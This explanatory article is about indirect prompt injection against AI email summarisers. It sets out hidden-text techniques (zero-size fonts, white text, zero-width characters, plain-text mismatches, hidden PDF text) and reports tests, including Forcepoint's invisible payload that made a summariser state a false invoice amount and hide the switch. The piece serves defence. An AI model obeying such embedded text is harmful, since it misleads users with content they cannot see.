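# AI Summaries of Untrusted Email and How Marketing Messages Can Steer the Assistant

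## What an AI email assistant does with a message

An AI email assistant uses a language model to summarise, sort, search or answer mail. Some assistants can also take actions such as archiving messages, adding appointments to a calendar or sending replies. As of 2026, Gmail, Apple Mail, Yahoo Mail and Outlook all include one, and several of them show summaries automatically.

Anyone who has a person's email address can send them a message, and the assistant may then process it. *Untrusted email* is any message whose author has no authority to instruct the assistant. This includes a newsletter the reader signed up for and a birthday note from an aunt, since the assistant works for neither sender. The term therefore doesn't imply bad intent. *Steering* means using text in a message to change what the assistant says or does in the sender's favour. Both criminals and many ordinary marketers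 have an interest in doing this.

Until recently, according to Digital Matters' *Email Marketing in the AI Inbox* (2026), subscribers saw a sender name, a subject line and a line of preview text before opening a message. Marketers could write all three, but now the mail provider's software writes part of what the reader sees. Oracle, whose agency designs email campaigns for other companies, called this "a huge loss for email marketers". Digital Matters checked the four providers' help pages in late September 2026 and found no documented way for a sender to shape an AI summary, though some senders look for undocumented ways.

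### One email in four versions

Take a fictitious coat shop that writes to its customers in November. It offers 20 per cent off winter coats until Sunday, last season's models excluded. Suppose the shop prepares the email in four versions:

- Version A is plain advertising, with nothing in it for the assistant in particular.
- Version B adds a hidden summary of the offer. The summary is accurate.
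- Version C adds a hidden summary that is false: it promises a bigger discount than the visible message and leaves out the exclusion.
- Version D adds text addressed to the assistant, in which the shop asks to be treated as the customer's preferred shop from now on.

*Hidden text* is text in a message's code that the reader does not see on screen. It is common in marketing mail, where many senders include a *preheader*, a short line written for the inbox preview and often hidden in the message body. A provider that treated all hidden text as an attack would misclassify many honest newsletters. In versions B and C, the shop uses the same technique but writes the hidden text for the AI assistant.

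### From the mail server to the screen

The email first reaches the customer's mail server, which checks whether the sending machine had permission to use the shop's domain, runs a spam filter, and files the message in a folder or tab. The coat shop writes from its own domain to people who signed up, so all four versions may well pass both checks. According to Digital Matters, Gmail's AI Inbox, a view that lists to-dos and topics, draws only on the Primary tab, so it leaves out any sale email that Gmail files under Promotions.

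Next, software extracts the text. An email contains code, images and address lines, and the mail provider decides which parts count as the message. Oracle tested this on phones of the iPhone 16 generation, with Apple Intelligence (Apple's set of AI features) and its Android counterpart. Neither picked up words in images. Android's AI used the subject line and Apple's ignored it. The results are too old to describe today's products, but they show how much the model's input can differ from what the customer sees. If the coat shop puts "20 per cent off" in a picture, the customer sees it but the model may not receive it. The model can also receive hidden text that the customer never sees.

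The assistant's software then assembles a *prompt*, the text the model works on. It combines the provider's standing instructions, a request, the extracted message and often other material, such as earlier mail or calendar entries. The user doesn't always write the request. In August 2026, Windows Latest's *Microsoft found another way to force Copilot on you in Outlook* described a new "Wrap up your day" button in Outlook. Clicking it opened Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, with a ready-made request for a brief on the last eight hours of mail, covering the Sent folder and the inbox's Focused and Other tabs. Microsoft had also chosen what the brief would contain, including a motivational phrase at the end. Outlook tends to put bulk mail under Other, so the coat shop's email would probably be included.

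A *language model* is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It computes which word fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. All the text a model can use when it produces an answer is its *context window*. The window is limited, so the software sometimes has to choose what to include. Microsoft explains in a training exercise, *Draft a meeting reply using Copilot in Outlook*, that Copilot may ignore the older messages in a long thread, and that it then shows a warning that the summary does not cover the full thread.

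Inside the context window, the shop's sentences and the provider's instructions are both text, and models do not reliably keep them apart. This makes *indirect prompt injection* possible, in which a model follows text in the material it is asked to process as if its user had ordered it. Simon Willison, a programmer, coined "prompt injection" in 2022, and Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023. Version D is an attempt at it, and a polite request can work in the same way as a command. Version C need not contain any instruction, because a false description can steer the summary if the model takes it for part of the advertisement and repeats it.

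The model's output is also text. If the task was a summary, the software displays it. Many assistants also give the model *tools*, which are functions it can call to do things such as send mail, open a link or save a memory. The model writes the call in an agreed format, and the software carries it out. A *memory* is a fact or preference that the assistant stores and uses in later conversations. A language model by itself keeps nothing between conversations, so the software saves the memory and puts it back into the context window when it seems relevant.

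Some assistants run the model on the user's device. Oracle described both phone systems it tested as working this way, and noted that this helps privacy because the mail stays on the phone. It does not protect against steering, because the sender's text still goes into the model.

The last step is to display the summary, and it matters whether this happens before or after the reader opens the message. In Oracle's tests, Apple's inbox summaries took up at most two lines, about 40 characters. That hardly leaves room for the discount, the deadline and the exclusion, so even an accurate summary of version A will probably omit something. A customer who deletes the email after reading only the summary never sees the rest. When the summary appears inside an open message, the reader can easily scroll to the original. Outlook may also add numbered citations that link to the messages behind a statement,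 according to Microsoft's *Summarize an email thread with Copilot in Outlook*, but a citation to version C would lead to an email whose false sentence the reader cannot see.

### What the four services do at the end of 2026

Of the four services, Apple goes furthest in summarizing email without being asked. Once a user turns on Apple Intelligence, the inbox shows a short summary under each unread email, including those from shops. The user can change a setting to see the first lines of the message instead. Longer summaries require a click.

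Gmail puts automatic summaries, which Google calls AI Overviews, at the top of long threads. Google made them free for all users in January 2026, at first only in English and in the United States (Google, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*). On 10 November, it began extending them to all users aged 18 or older of Workspace, its suite for offices and schools (Google, 2026). The summaries are on by default, but both administrators and users can turn them off.

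That default applies only when the user has Google's "smart features" enabled. Google's *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview* lists the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as places where the Workspace smart features are off by default. An adult Workspace user in Ohio will therefore tend to get summaries until somebody turns them off, while one in Lyon presumably gets none until somebody turns smart features on. Turning smart features off to stop the summaries also disables AI-assisted writing and proofreading across Workspace, according to Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries*. On the same help page, Google warns that its Gemini features may produce inaccurate information and asks users not to rely on them for professional advice.

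It is less clear whether Gmail summarizes a single advertisement. Digital Matters noticed that Google writes of "long email conversations" and does not state whether a one-message newsletter gets a summary. In the one documented case, on phones and tablets, an overview can appear for an email that contains a to-do with a deadline "required from you". A sale that ends on Sunday has a deadline but requires nothing from the reader, and software has to make that distinction, which isn't trivial. A member of the Yahoo Mail team described a similar difficulty in The AI Summit's *AI meets inbox innovation*: brands put "Follow us on Instagram" in their signatures, which is worded like a task but isn't something the reader has to do.

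Yahoo Mail introduced AI previews and summaries in 2024. CMSWire's *Apple, Yahoo create worrisome trends for email marketers* reported that both seemed to be on by default at launch. By September 2026, the settings included a toggle, according to Digital Matters. Yahoo also added one-line summaries to the inbox view of its mobile app (Yahoo, 2024). The Yahoo team member said the company had focused its summaries on mail from individuals. If that still holds, the coat shop's email may get no summary there.

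In Outlook, the user normally requests a summary by clicking a button above the thread. Another button summarizes attached PDF, Word and PowerPoint files. Microsoft extended one-click thread summaries to people without a Copilot licence (*Copilot chat now available to summarize emails for more users*, 2025). But Outlook increasingly summarizes email without being asked. Redmond (2026), in *New Outlook’s Copilot-Driven Summaries*, found the morning briefing and nightly wrap-up excessive. The Windows Latest reviewer found no switch for the wrap-up alerts, and when he turned Copilot off in Outlook's settings, they came back the next day. Touil (2026) reported in *Microsoft Today* that in late November Microsoft previewed another briefing, Today, which draws on email, calendar and chats.

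Users can also ask questions about a whole mailbox. Google's example is a search for the plumber who quoted for a bathroom renovation a year ago. Google limits these answers to English, the United States and certain paid plans, according to its help page *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*. Copilot Chat in Outlook also works across the inbox and calendar, and Microsoft's *Copilot Chat in Outlook expands to reason over inbox* (2025) describes this feature for users without a Copilot licence. A sender's email can therefore influence an answer long after it arrives.

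Copilot in Outlook has the widest documented range of actions. When a user types a command, it can archive, delete, move or junk messages and create inbox rules, which also apply to future mail. It asks for confirmation only when a command affects more than five emails. In April 2026 Microsoft introduced what Sareen (2026), in *Copilot in Outlook*, called "agentic experiences", in which Copilot keeps sorting mail and rescheduling conflicting meetings without a new command each time. IT Brief reported that Microsoft offered these functions through Frontier, its early-access programme, and that users can watch the work and intervene.

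The other three services mostly suggest actions for the user to accept. Gmail offers a "Remind me" button beside a task. Its AI Inbox can pull information from Calendar and lets users reply to mail directly. In October, Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that Google was bringing AI Inbox to Workspace accounts, in English and in the United States only. In iOS 27, Apple Mail may suggest a calendar event or parcel tracking above a message, according to 9to5Mac. Yahoo's Planner goes further and adds entries directly to a calendar and to-do list. Yahoo (2026) presented it as the first major step toward "a more agentic Yahoo Mail".

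### What a sender can achieve

A message that steers the assistant can distort its summary, change a later answer or trigger an unwanted action. These outcomes need different defences, and a product that prevents one can still allow another.

Version C is meant to distort the summary. The customer reads about a bigger discount than the shop offers and may click. The harm is usually modest, and the customer usually notices the error on opening the email or reaching the till, but it could be serious if the message were from a bank or a doctor instead of a coat advertisement. Every service that summarises email is exposed to this, even one with no memory or tools.

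In version D, the shop wants to change a later answer. In January the customer asks the assistant where to buy boots, and the assistant lists the coat shop first. The shop's request could most obviously carry over through the assistant's memory, but an assistant that searches the whole mailbox may not need memory, since it can retrieve the November email and put the request back into the context window. This is much harder for the customer to notice than a wrong discount, because the email is no longer on the screen and the recommendation looks like any other.

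An assistant needs tools to take an unwanted action. None of the four versions contains a request for one, but an assistant that turns dates into calendar entries might add the last day of the sale to the customer's calendar after reading version A, even if the shop didn't try to trick it. A criminal who gets text into the same context window would want to do more, and how much they could do depends largely on which tools the provider has connected and which of them run without confirmation.

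Version B does not fit neatly into any of these cases. The hidden summary is true, and it may give the customer a better account of the offer than the model would have written from a page of pictures. But the shop still chose which facts to put first, and because the summary is hidden, the customer cannot see that it did.

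## Decide which attempts to influence a summary are acceptable

Developers have to decide which attempts to influence a summary are unacceptable before they can stop them. Every advertisement tries to influence its reader, and a shop that moves its discount into the first sentence because software will read it also influences the summary, but nobody would call that an attack. If developers don't make this decision, a filter may block honest newsletters for their preheaders and still let through the coat shop's version C, which gives the assistant no instructions.

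### What marketers openly do

Most of marketers' advice to each other concerns visible text. Stripo's *How marketers can influence AI summaries in Gmail and Apple Mail* recommends a scannable structure with the offer placed early, in text and not only in an image. In *Your Email Is Being Summarized Before Anyone Reads It*, Slyman (2026) advises putting the core message in the first one or two sentences. Salesforce's *How to Win the Battle for Attention in the Agentic Email Inbox* narrows this to the first 100 characters and suggests having an AI summarise the draft in 15 words to check whether the summary keeps the reason for writing. Most of this advice also helps human readers.

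Some companies add text to their emails mainly for the software that summarizes them. MediaPost's *True Summaries* reports that Hickory Farms put live text into a template that had been mostly images and found the summaries "a little more accurate". The same article passes on a tip to put marketing copy in the footer, which customers can see but few read.

Salesforce also advises companies to phrase tasks as directives, such as "Pay your $50 utility bill by Friday" instead of "Your bill is ready", because Gemini, Google's AI model, is then more likely to include them in its briefing. This wording helps someone with a bill to pay, but it works just as well for an advertisement that imitates a bill. In MarTech's *Gmail’s AI Inbox may redefine deliverability*, the newsletter founder Manu Cinca predicted that marketers would start disguising their emails as to-dos and events. Gabby Kustner, of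 the marketing software company Customer.io, had received such an email that morning. Its subject line falsely claimed that a campaign was pausing and that she had to act. Kustner expects the trick to work once before the sender's emails start going to spam.

Gmail also has an official channel for machine-readable offers. Google's *Annotate emails in the Promotions tab* explains how a sender can add a block of labelled data to an email's code, containing a description of the offer, a discount code, start and end times and a link. The customer doesn't see the block, but Gmail turns it into a badge next to the subject line or a "deal card", a small visual summary that can also appear inside the email. The coat shop could enter its 20 per cent discount and its Sunday deadline. Google lists no field for exclusions, so the shop would have to mention the exclusion of last season's models in the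 short description or omit it. Stripo points out that Gmail doesn't always display what the sender supplies, because it applies quality filters and frequency limits. Google documents the data as a source for badges and cards, not for Gemini's summaries.

Two marketing platforms go further and help customers write text meant only for the AI. Zeta Global calls its feature "Hidden Summary for AI". Version B is the honest use of such a feature because its hidden summary is accurate.

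Adobe's tool is part of Journey Optimizer, its software for running marketing campaigns. An email usually carries its content twice, once as HTML with the full design and once as plain text for programs that can't display HTML. In April 2026, Adobe's *Optimize email text for AI inboxes* described the tool as rewriting only the plain-text part. According to the current help page, Adobe's *Optimize email for AI inboxes*, the tool now generates a version separate from both the HTML and the plain text. When the marketer clicks a button, a model writes this version with coupons, discounts and calls to action first. The marketer can edit it before confirming it, and the visible design doesn't change. Adobe doesn't explain on the page where the extra version sits in the message or promise that any assistant will use it.

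Adobe also tells marketers to regenerate the extra version whenever they change the HTML. Suppose the coat shop cuts its discount from 20 to 15 per cent on the morning of the mailing and updates the visible email, but forgets to regenerate the hidden summary, which still lists 20 per cent. Version B has then become something like version C, although nobody at the shop meant to deceive anyone.

### The argument for hidden summaries

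Marketers have a real grievance, which White puts most forcefully in *We’ve Lost Preview Text for Email. Are Subject Lines Next?* White is a vice president at Zeta, which sells one of the remedies. He argues that mail providers have replaced brands' own text with text extracted by software, and that the software gets offers wrong. For example, a Gmail deal card announced 50 per cent off at the retailer Duluth Trading when that was not the offer. Senders can't opt out of these cards, which he estimates push at least 40 per cent of the brand's own content out of the preview pane. When a card or summary is wrong, customers complain to the shop rather than to Google.

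White expects such a complaint to end in court. He points to Air Canada, which had to honour a refund its chatbot had offered against company policy, and imagines a customer suing a retailer for refusing a discount that appeared only in an AI summary. If providers insist on summarising offers and retailers have to pay for the providers' mistakes, it seems fair to let retailers supply the facts.

Salesforce warns that a summary may leave out the content of image-based emails entirely. In that case, an accurate hidden summary helps the customer as well as the sender.

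Marketers can also cite precedents. Mail providers have displayed preheaders for years, and Salesforce still considers them "very valuable". Gmail's promotion data is invisible code that Google itself asks for. Text for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, is another example. Google's spam policies for web search forbid hidden text that serves only to manipulate search engines, but expressly allow text that only screen readers can reach if it is meant to improve their users' experience. One could argue that an AI assistant is similar because it can't see the design either.

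These precedents are weaker than they look. The inbox shows a preheader word for word, so the customer can compare it with the email. Promotion data appears as a badge or card, and a screen reader reads the hidden text aloud to a person. A summariser, however, mixes a hidden summary with the rest of the message and writes something new, so the customer cannot tell which parts came from the hidden summary.

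The need for hidden summaries may also be shrinking. Inbox Monster, which reviews how different services summarise marketing mail, quotes Beth Kittle, a consultant at the email company Twilio SendGrid, who was "shocked at how accurate Gemini could be" with complex messages on several topics. That is one practitioner's impression, and it doesn't refute White's examples of wrong discounts. But Hickory Farms got better summaries by adding text that customers can see. The coat shop could do the same with one visible line above its pictures. The line would compromise its design a little, and avoiding that is a modest reason for a provider to let unseen text into its model.

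### The argument against them

The plainest objection to hidden text is that recipients can't check it. Someone who doubts the summary of version C will open the email, look for the bigger discount and not find it. They will probably conclude that the AI made a mistake and blame the mail provider, not the shop that wrote the false sentence. Adobe warns its customers that people who rely on previews may never see the full design or the legal footer, so the hidden version may be the only one that affects some recipients.

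Hidden text can also serve the sender at the reader's expense even if it contains nothing false. Adobe offers its tool partly because assistants may search the web for other coupons from the same brand and add them to the answer. Adobe calls this behaviour "useful to end users" but says that it "dilutes control for marketers". A customer who asks about an offer would presumably like to know about a better coupon, even though the shop would rather they didn't.

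A summariser that accepts hidden text from the coat shop will accept it from everyone else too, and where the text sits in an email doesn't show whether it is true. Gibney, of the security company Forcepoint, tested a single email summariser without protective measures, using harmless emails and emails with a hidden injected instruction, and defined success in advance. The hidden text changed the summary, and nothing in the result told the reader so. Gmail or Outlook might not have failed the same laboratory test, but a developer who connects a model to a mailbox without adding safeguards has this problem.

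Hidden commands have turned up outside email too. *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025) discusses research papers, mostly in computer science, that contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise the work. Schneier called this an obvious extension of a trick people had already tried on software that sorts job applications. The incentive is much like the coat shop's, because software reads the writer's text before a person makes a decision, and that person doesn't see everything the software reads.

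Criminals were hiding text in email long before AI summaries existed. *Too salty to handle*, from the security research group Cisco Talos, reports widespread use of "hidden text salting", in which attackers add irrelevant, invisible content to malicious messages so that security software won't recognise them. A provider that wanted to allow honest hidden summaries would have to distinguish them from this malicious text.

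Hidden summaries also affect competition, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. If a hidden summary gives one coat shop better placement, its rivals need one too. Once they all have one, none gains much, and the customer's assistant reads more advertising per message, which the customer never agreed to and can't see.

### What the mail providers' rules cover

On paper, Google has already settled the matter. Its *Email sender guidelines* state, "Don’t use HTML and CSS to hide content in your messages," and warn that doing so might cause Gmail to treat a message as spam. HTML and CSS are the languages that determine an email's structure and appearance.

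Taken literally, the instruction forbids versions B and C, a hidden version D, most preheaders, and the common practice of showing one layout on a phone and another on a computer. Email specialists therefore read it more narrowly. Word to the Wise's *No, Google doesn’t hate responsive design* (2024) explains that Google is targeting spammers who load their mail with hidden text so that a spam filter sees something different from what the recipient sees. It reassures marketers that they needn't worry about mail that is "responsive, not deceptive". Validity's *What You Need to Know About Gmail’s Updated Sender Guidelines* similarly reads the instruction as a ban on large blocks of text meant to fool a filter with content that a person wouldn't see.

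Under this narrower reading, version B is probably fine, because its hidden text agrees with the visible offer and isn't there to get past a filter. Version C is much closer to what the specialists describe, because it presents one offer to the software and another to the customer, though the software is a summariser rather than a spam filter. It also breaks a more general rule on the same page, that message content should be accurate and not misleading. That rule applies whether or not anything is hidden.

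Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* has a table of violations and their consequences. The table covers missing authentication, high spam rates and missing unsubscribe links, among other things, but not hidden content. Gmail's filters may still count hidden text against a message. The guidelines also apply only to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts, so they don't cover a message from the coat shop to a customer's work address on Google Workspace, where Google is now rolling out automatic summaries.

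When Yahoo began to enforce new sender rules in February 2024, its *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* had no rule on hidden text in the body of an email. It did prohibit misleading header information and deceptive subject lines, and it required all senders, wherever they are, to comply with the CAN-SPAM Act, the American anti-spam law.

Google's rules for websites are much clearer. Its spam policies for web search prohibit hiding text to manipulate search engines, and they count attempts to manipulate generative AI responses as spam. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google made the rule on AI responses explicit on 15 May 2026 and described the change as a clarification of existing rules. A shop that hid a flattering summary on its website to influence Google's AI answers would risk losing its place in the search results. Google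 has published no equivalent rule for the same summary hidden in an email to a Gmail user.

### What the law covers

No court or regulator appears to have ruled against a sender over text aimed at an AI email summary. This isn't surprising, since the technique is new and the harm to any one customer is small and hard to notice. Older cases about text and tactics aimed at other software give some idea of how a court might reason.

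The closest case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology NV v Bert Peelaers* (2013), a dispute between two Belgian makers of laser sorting machines. One of them, Visys, had put the names of its rival's machines into its website's *metatags*, descriptive words in a page's code that visitors don't see and search engines may read. When a court official typed "Best Laser Sorter" into Google in 2008, Visys came up second, after its rival. The Belgian courts disagreed about whether this broke the rules on misleading and comparative advertising, and asked the European court whether metatags were advertising.

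The court noted that the law defines advertising as a representation "in any form" made to promote goods or services. It reasoned that the rules of fair competition should cover any steps a trader takes to promote sales that can influence what consumers do. According to D Young & Co's *BEST*, the court confirmed that using metatags can count as advertising. So text can fall under advertising law even if only a machine reads it. The coat shop could hardly defend version C by saying that no customer saw the false sentence, since its content was meant to reach customers through the summary. But the ruling concerned websites, and it settled only what counts as advertising, not what counts as misleading. The directives behind it protect businesses from each other, so a competing coat shop could use the ruling more directly than a disappointed customer could.

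An American case points the other way, at least for honest senders. In *Kleffman v. Vonage* (2010), the California Supreme Court considered whether a company falsified its header information by sending advertisements from several domain names to get past spam filters. Craig Kleffman had received 11 such emails from the telephone company Vonage, some from domains with nonsensical names. The court found no violation, holding that an email with an accurate and traceable domain name makes no false statement, according to MediaPost's *California Court Backs Vonage In Spam Lawsuit*. That part of the law required something false, so getting past a filter wasn't enough. By analogy, version B would be safe and version C would not, though the provision covered headers, not the body of a message.

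In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for public comments on a proposed policy statement about the accuracy of AI systems. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes the proposal as directed at AI companies that steer their own products in ways their customers don't expect. The proposal isn't about a business, such as a coat shop, that steers somebody else's product. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one concerned a company's claims that its AI tool could replace human work.

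Version D is the hardest to judge. A shop that asks an assistant to prefer it makes no claim about a coat, a price or a deadline, so laws against false statements have little to apply to. Yet version D may affect more of the customer's purchases than a wrong discount would.

### Four criteria

Neither the providers' rules nor the law settles which attempts are acceptable, so developers need their own rule. Four criteria cover most of what senders do: whether the recipient can see the text, whether it matches the visible offer, whether it describes the offer or gives the assistant a command, and whether it is meant to affect this summary or later answers.

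| Version | Visible? | Matches the visible offer? | Describes or commands? | Aims at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain advertising | Yes | Yes | Describes | This summary, if anything | Accept |
| B: accurate hidden summary | No | Yes | Describes | This summary | Tolerate, but don't use |
| C: false hidden summary | No | No | Describes | This summary | Reject |
| D: request for preference | Either | Nothing to compare | Commands | Later answers | Reject |

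It makes more sense to ask whether the recipient sees the text anywhere than whether it is visible in the message body. Preheaders and Gmail's promotion data are hidden in the code but appear on the screen, so they should pass. Visible text can still be unacceptable. Version D would be no more acceptable if the shop printed its request in large red letters, and Kustner's fake "Action Required" email was entirely visible.

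Whether a hidden summary matches the visible email also depends on what it leaves out. A summary that promised 20 per cent off winter coats without mentioning last season's models would contain nothing false, but some customers would still go to the till expecting the wrong price.

In the distinction between describing and commanding, only commands to the assistant count. Advertisements are full of commands to the customer, such as "shop now", and a filter that flagged every imperative would catch nearly every advertisement. A borderline case comes from Salesforce, which recommends including lines that Gemini can easily cite, such as "Ask me about early check-in". In a hotel's email, "me" is the hotel. If an assistant repeats the line in its own answer, "me" seems to be the assistant, and the hotel's offer becomes the assistant's suggestion. The hotel's sentence is acceptable, but the assistant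 should attribute it to the hotel.

Honest advertising may also affect what an assistant says later. Tyler Cook, an email marketer quoted by MarTech, expects people to search their inboxes through chat, and advises brands to plan their content so that they appear in the results. If a customer asks in January which shops have written about boots, and the coat shop has, it belongs in the answer. The assistant can include a shop because its old email is relevant, but shouldn't favor the shop because the email contained an instruction to do so. Microsoft has found companies trying to gain that kind of preference through assistants' memories.

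Version B remains the difficult one. A developer could allow hidden summaries only if they match the visible email, but the software would have to read the visible email to check. If the offer appears as text, the software can make the comparison, but the model could have summarised that text without the hidden summary. The same is true if the offer appears only in pictures that the software can read. If the software can't read the pictures, which is when marketers most want hidden summaries, it has nothing to compare the hidden summary with. Hidden text is therefore either unnecessary or impossible to verify, so a summariser loses very little by ignoring it.

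A provider can ignore the text without punishing the sender. Shops that use Zeta's or Adobe's tool as intended are trying to get their own offer described correctly, and sending their mail to the spam folder would mostly harm customers who had signed up for it. But a hidden false offer or a command to the assistant can reasonably count against the sender, with some allowance for a shop that changed its discount and forgot to update the text.

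## Choose which text of the message reaches the model

The software has to find hidden text before a summariser can ignore it. Emails have no reliable label for hidden text, so the developer has to decide how much work to put into detecting it.

### Why people and programs read different emails

An email's HTML and plain-text copies don't have to match, and the customer's mail program normally displays the HTML copy. Giving the model the plain-text copy rules out white-on-white text, since plain text has no styling, but the coat shop could still promise its bigger discount in that copy alone. Most customers would never see the promise, and the shop wouldn't have had to hide anything. Criminals have exploited this kind of mismatch too. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) describes an evasion method that relies on spam filters preferring the plain-text copy.

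In the HTML copy, senders hide text with styling. Cisco Talos, which monitored the practice in malicious mail from March 2024 to July 2025, sorts the methods into three groups: changing the text itself, for example by making it tiny or the same colour as the background; switching off its display; and shrinking or clipping the box that contains it. Preheaders rely on the same methods. Resend's *Email changes coming to iOS 18* explains that the sender puts a line at the very top of the code and hides it in the opened message, but the line still appears in the inbox, which previews the first words it finds. Talos found a phishing email impersonating the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield with the preheader "FOUR yummy soup recipes just for you!"

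HTML can also contain comments, which are notes in the code that no mail program displays, and *alt text*, which describes a picture for people who can't see it. In another phishing email, Talos found characters with no width between the letters of "Norton LifeLock". A person still sees the brand name, but a program searching for it finds a different string of characters.

Mail programs usually copy the earlier messages into a reply, and many hide the copy behind a small button. The copy is ordinary text, so a sender can edit it or make up a whole conversation.

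Attachments can also contain hidden text. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. Both also solved a problem that Howard had put in the file's text but that was not visible on the page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points to research on manipulated fonts, which make the letters on a PDF page differ from the letters a program extracts. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) reports that two common extraction programs pass on hidden text in Word files as if it were part of the document. If a developer cleans up the message but feeds the attachment to the model unchecked, hidden text can still reach the model.

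### Pass the raw source

The easiest options are to give the model the message's whole code, or to run it through a converter that deletes the HTML tags and keeps all the words between them. Passing the whole code gives the model everything, including the preheader, the alt text and, if the email has separate layouts for phones and computers, both layouts, but it doesn't block anything either.

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) measured how hidden instructions affect summaries of web pages, which are also written in HTML. They made two versions of each of 141 pages, one clean and one with an instruction visitors wouldn't see, and gave two models each page's full code and visible text. The hidden instruction changed 29 per cent of the summaries by Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 16 per cent of those by Google's Gemma 9B. One summary of customer reviews was written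 in the voice of a pirate. All the instructions that worked were in page descriptions, comments, transparent text or scripts, and none were in alt text. Supplying the visible text alongside the code didn't prevent the effect. Both models are far behind today's best, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

In July 2025, IT Brew (2025) reported a demonstration of the same problem in a real email product. White, zero-size text in an email made Gemini add a false warning with a phony tech-support number to its summary.

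This kind of failure is hard to spot because, as in version C, nothing in the visible email explains the false statement.

### Forcepoint's experiment

Forcepoint's laboratory test from August 2026 shows such a failure in detail. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes an Outlook add-in that sent an email's body and headers (lines such as sender, date and subject) to a small program. The program merged them into one text and passed it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a two-sentence request for a summary. The add-in then displayed the answer. All the data was synthetic.

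Gibney used two versions of a business email that mentioned an invoice. The altered version also contained invisible text with a different date, an amount more than five times as high, and instructions for the summariser to use these and not to mention the switch. On screen, the two versions looked almost identical, apart from some extra white space above the sign-off.

The recipient of the altered email saw 537 characters, but the model received 1,009. The other 472 were the hidden text. Since the visible and hidden text account for all 1,009 characters, the software had apparently removed the HTML tags before passing the message to the model. That left the hidden words in place but removed the evidence that they were hidden.

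Gibney set four criteria in advance and ran each version ten times:

| The summary contains | Clean email | Altered email |
|---|---|---|
| The false amount, 46,200 euros | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The false date, 3 September | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A person named in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The real deadline, 21 August | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The model reported the hidden account and dropped the visible one, without pointing out that they conflicted. Outlook's normal compose window removes most hiding styles from pasted text, but Outlook left them in place when Gibney sent the email from a program.

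Gibney acknowledges that the test covered one message and one model, and that the summariser had no guardrails, which Gibney calls "the most vulnerable way a system like this could be built". Gibney set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, to 0 so that the test would be reproducible, and notes that the test doesn't show what happens at higher settings. At 0, the ten runs are also close to repetitions of a single run. Ten successes out of ten therefore mean that this email worked dependably against this summariser, not that hidden text in general succeeds at that rate. The test also didn't show whether the hiding or the instruction was responsible, because the altered email combined them.

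ReversingLabs, another security company, later reported that Gibney said the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions. The experiment doesn't support that claim, because Gibney built the summariser for the test and left out every recommended protection. In the same article, Steve Wilson, who co-chairs an AI security project at the non-profit OWASP, called the work a good educational demonstration but said he had seen no evidence that the technique had become routine in large-scale email attacks.

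### Strip known hiding styles

A developer can list the styles that hide text, then delete every element in the email's code that uses one, along with all comments. This would have removed Forcepoint's hidden text, which had a font size of zero. Wilson argues persuasively that it's much easier to notice that an email contains a lot of text the recipient can't see than to decide whether a sentence is secretly an instruction to a model.

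Removing text hidden by styling doesn't remove invisible characters, so they need a separate step. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in web content, therefore combines a tool that removes hidden elements with one that cleans up the characters. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign of fake invoices for about $88,000, observed on 22 October, in which criminals used both styling and invisible characters to hide instructions for email assistants. Persian and several Indian languages use some zero-width characters in normal spelling, so deleting them all can introduce spelling errors. This hardly matters for a summary, but the software shouldn't change the email itself.

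Any such list will be incomplete. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes many ways of hiding text in web pages and PDFs, such as covering it with a picture, and argues that a check for hidden text must not depend on how the text was hidden. The most common way is to match the text to its background. No single style can be listed for this, because white text is invisible on white but readable on a dark banner. A filter that deleted all white text would remove the headline from many advertisements.

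Deleting hidden text only when it contains a command would let version C through. It would also miss the ordinary marketing copy that Sublime Security found hidden in a fake cloud-storage renewal notice, apparently put there so that AI filters would classify the message as harmless. To block both, a developer has to remove all hidden text.

Stripping hidden text removes preheaders and can damage legitimate layouts. An email with separate layouts for phones and computers hides each one on some screens. A crude filter that deletes anything with a hiding rule may delete both, leaving an empty or nearly empty summary. That failure is easy to see, but if the filter misses a hiding method, the result looks the same as a failure with the raw source.

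Talos compared spam with legitimate mail between 30 July and 1 September 2025 by searching for a handful of common hiding styles in emails that its customers had reclassified. It found these styles far more often in spam, a category that here included phishing and other threats. It published the shares only as a chart.

The comparison is weaker evidence about hidden text than it first appears, because Talos counted styles without checking what they hid. Marketers often use the same styles to hide a *tracking pixel*, a tiny image with no text that reports when someone opens the email. Responsive designs use them to hide layouts meant for other devices. Talos mentions both uses, yet concludes that hidden irrelevant text occurs very frequently, "if not always", in spam rather than in legitimate mail, which a search for styles can't establish. The sample may also over-represent messages that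 are hard to classify, because customers had changed the classification of these emails.

Many malicious emails also contain no hidden text. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* found substantial invisible text in 59 emails, about 15 per cent of those it examined.

### Pass only what appears on screen

Gibney's first recommendation is to extract the text the user sees and pass only that to the model. The software *renders* the email, working out the page as a mail program would draw it, and checks the result, so it doesn't need a list of tricks for hiding text.

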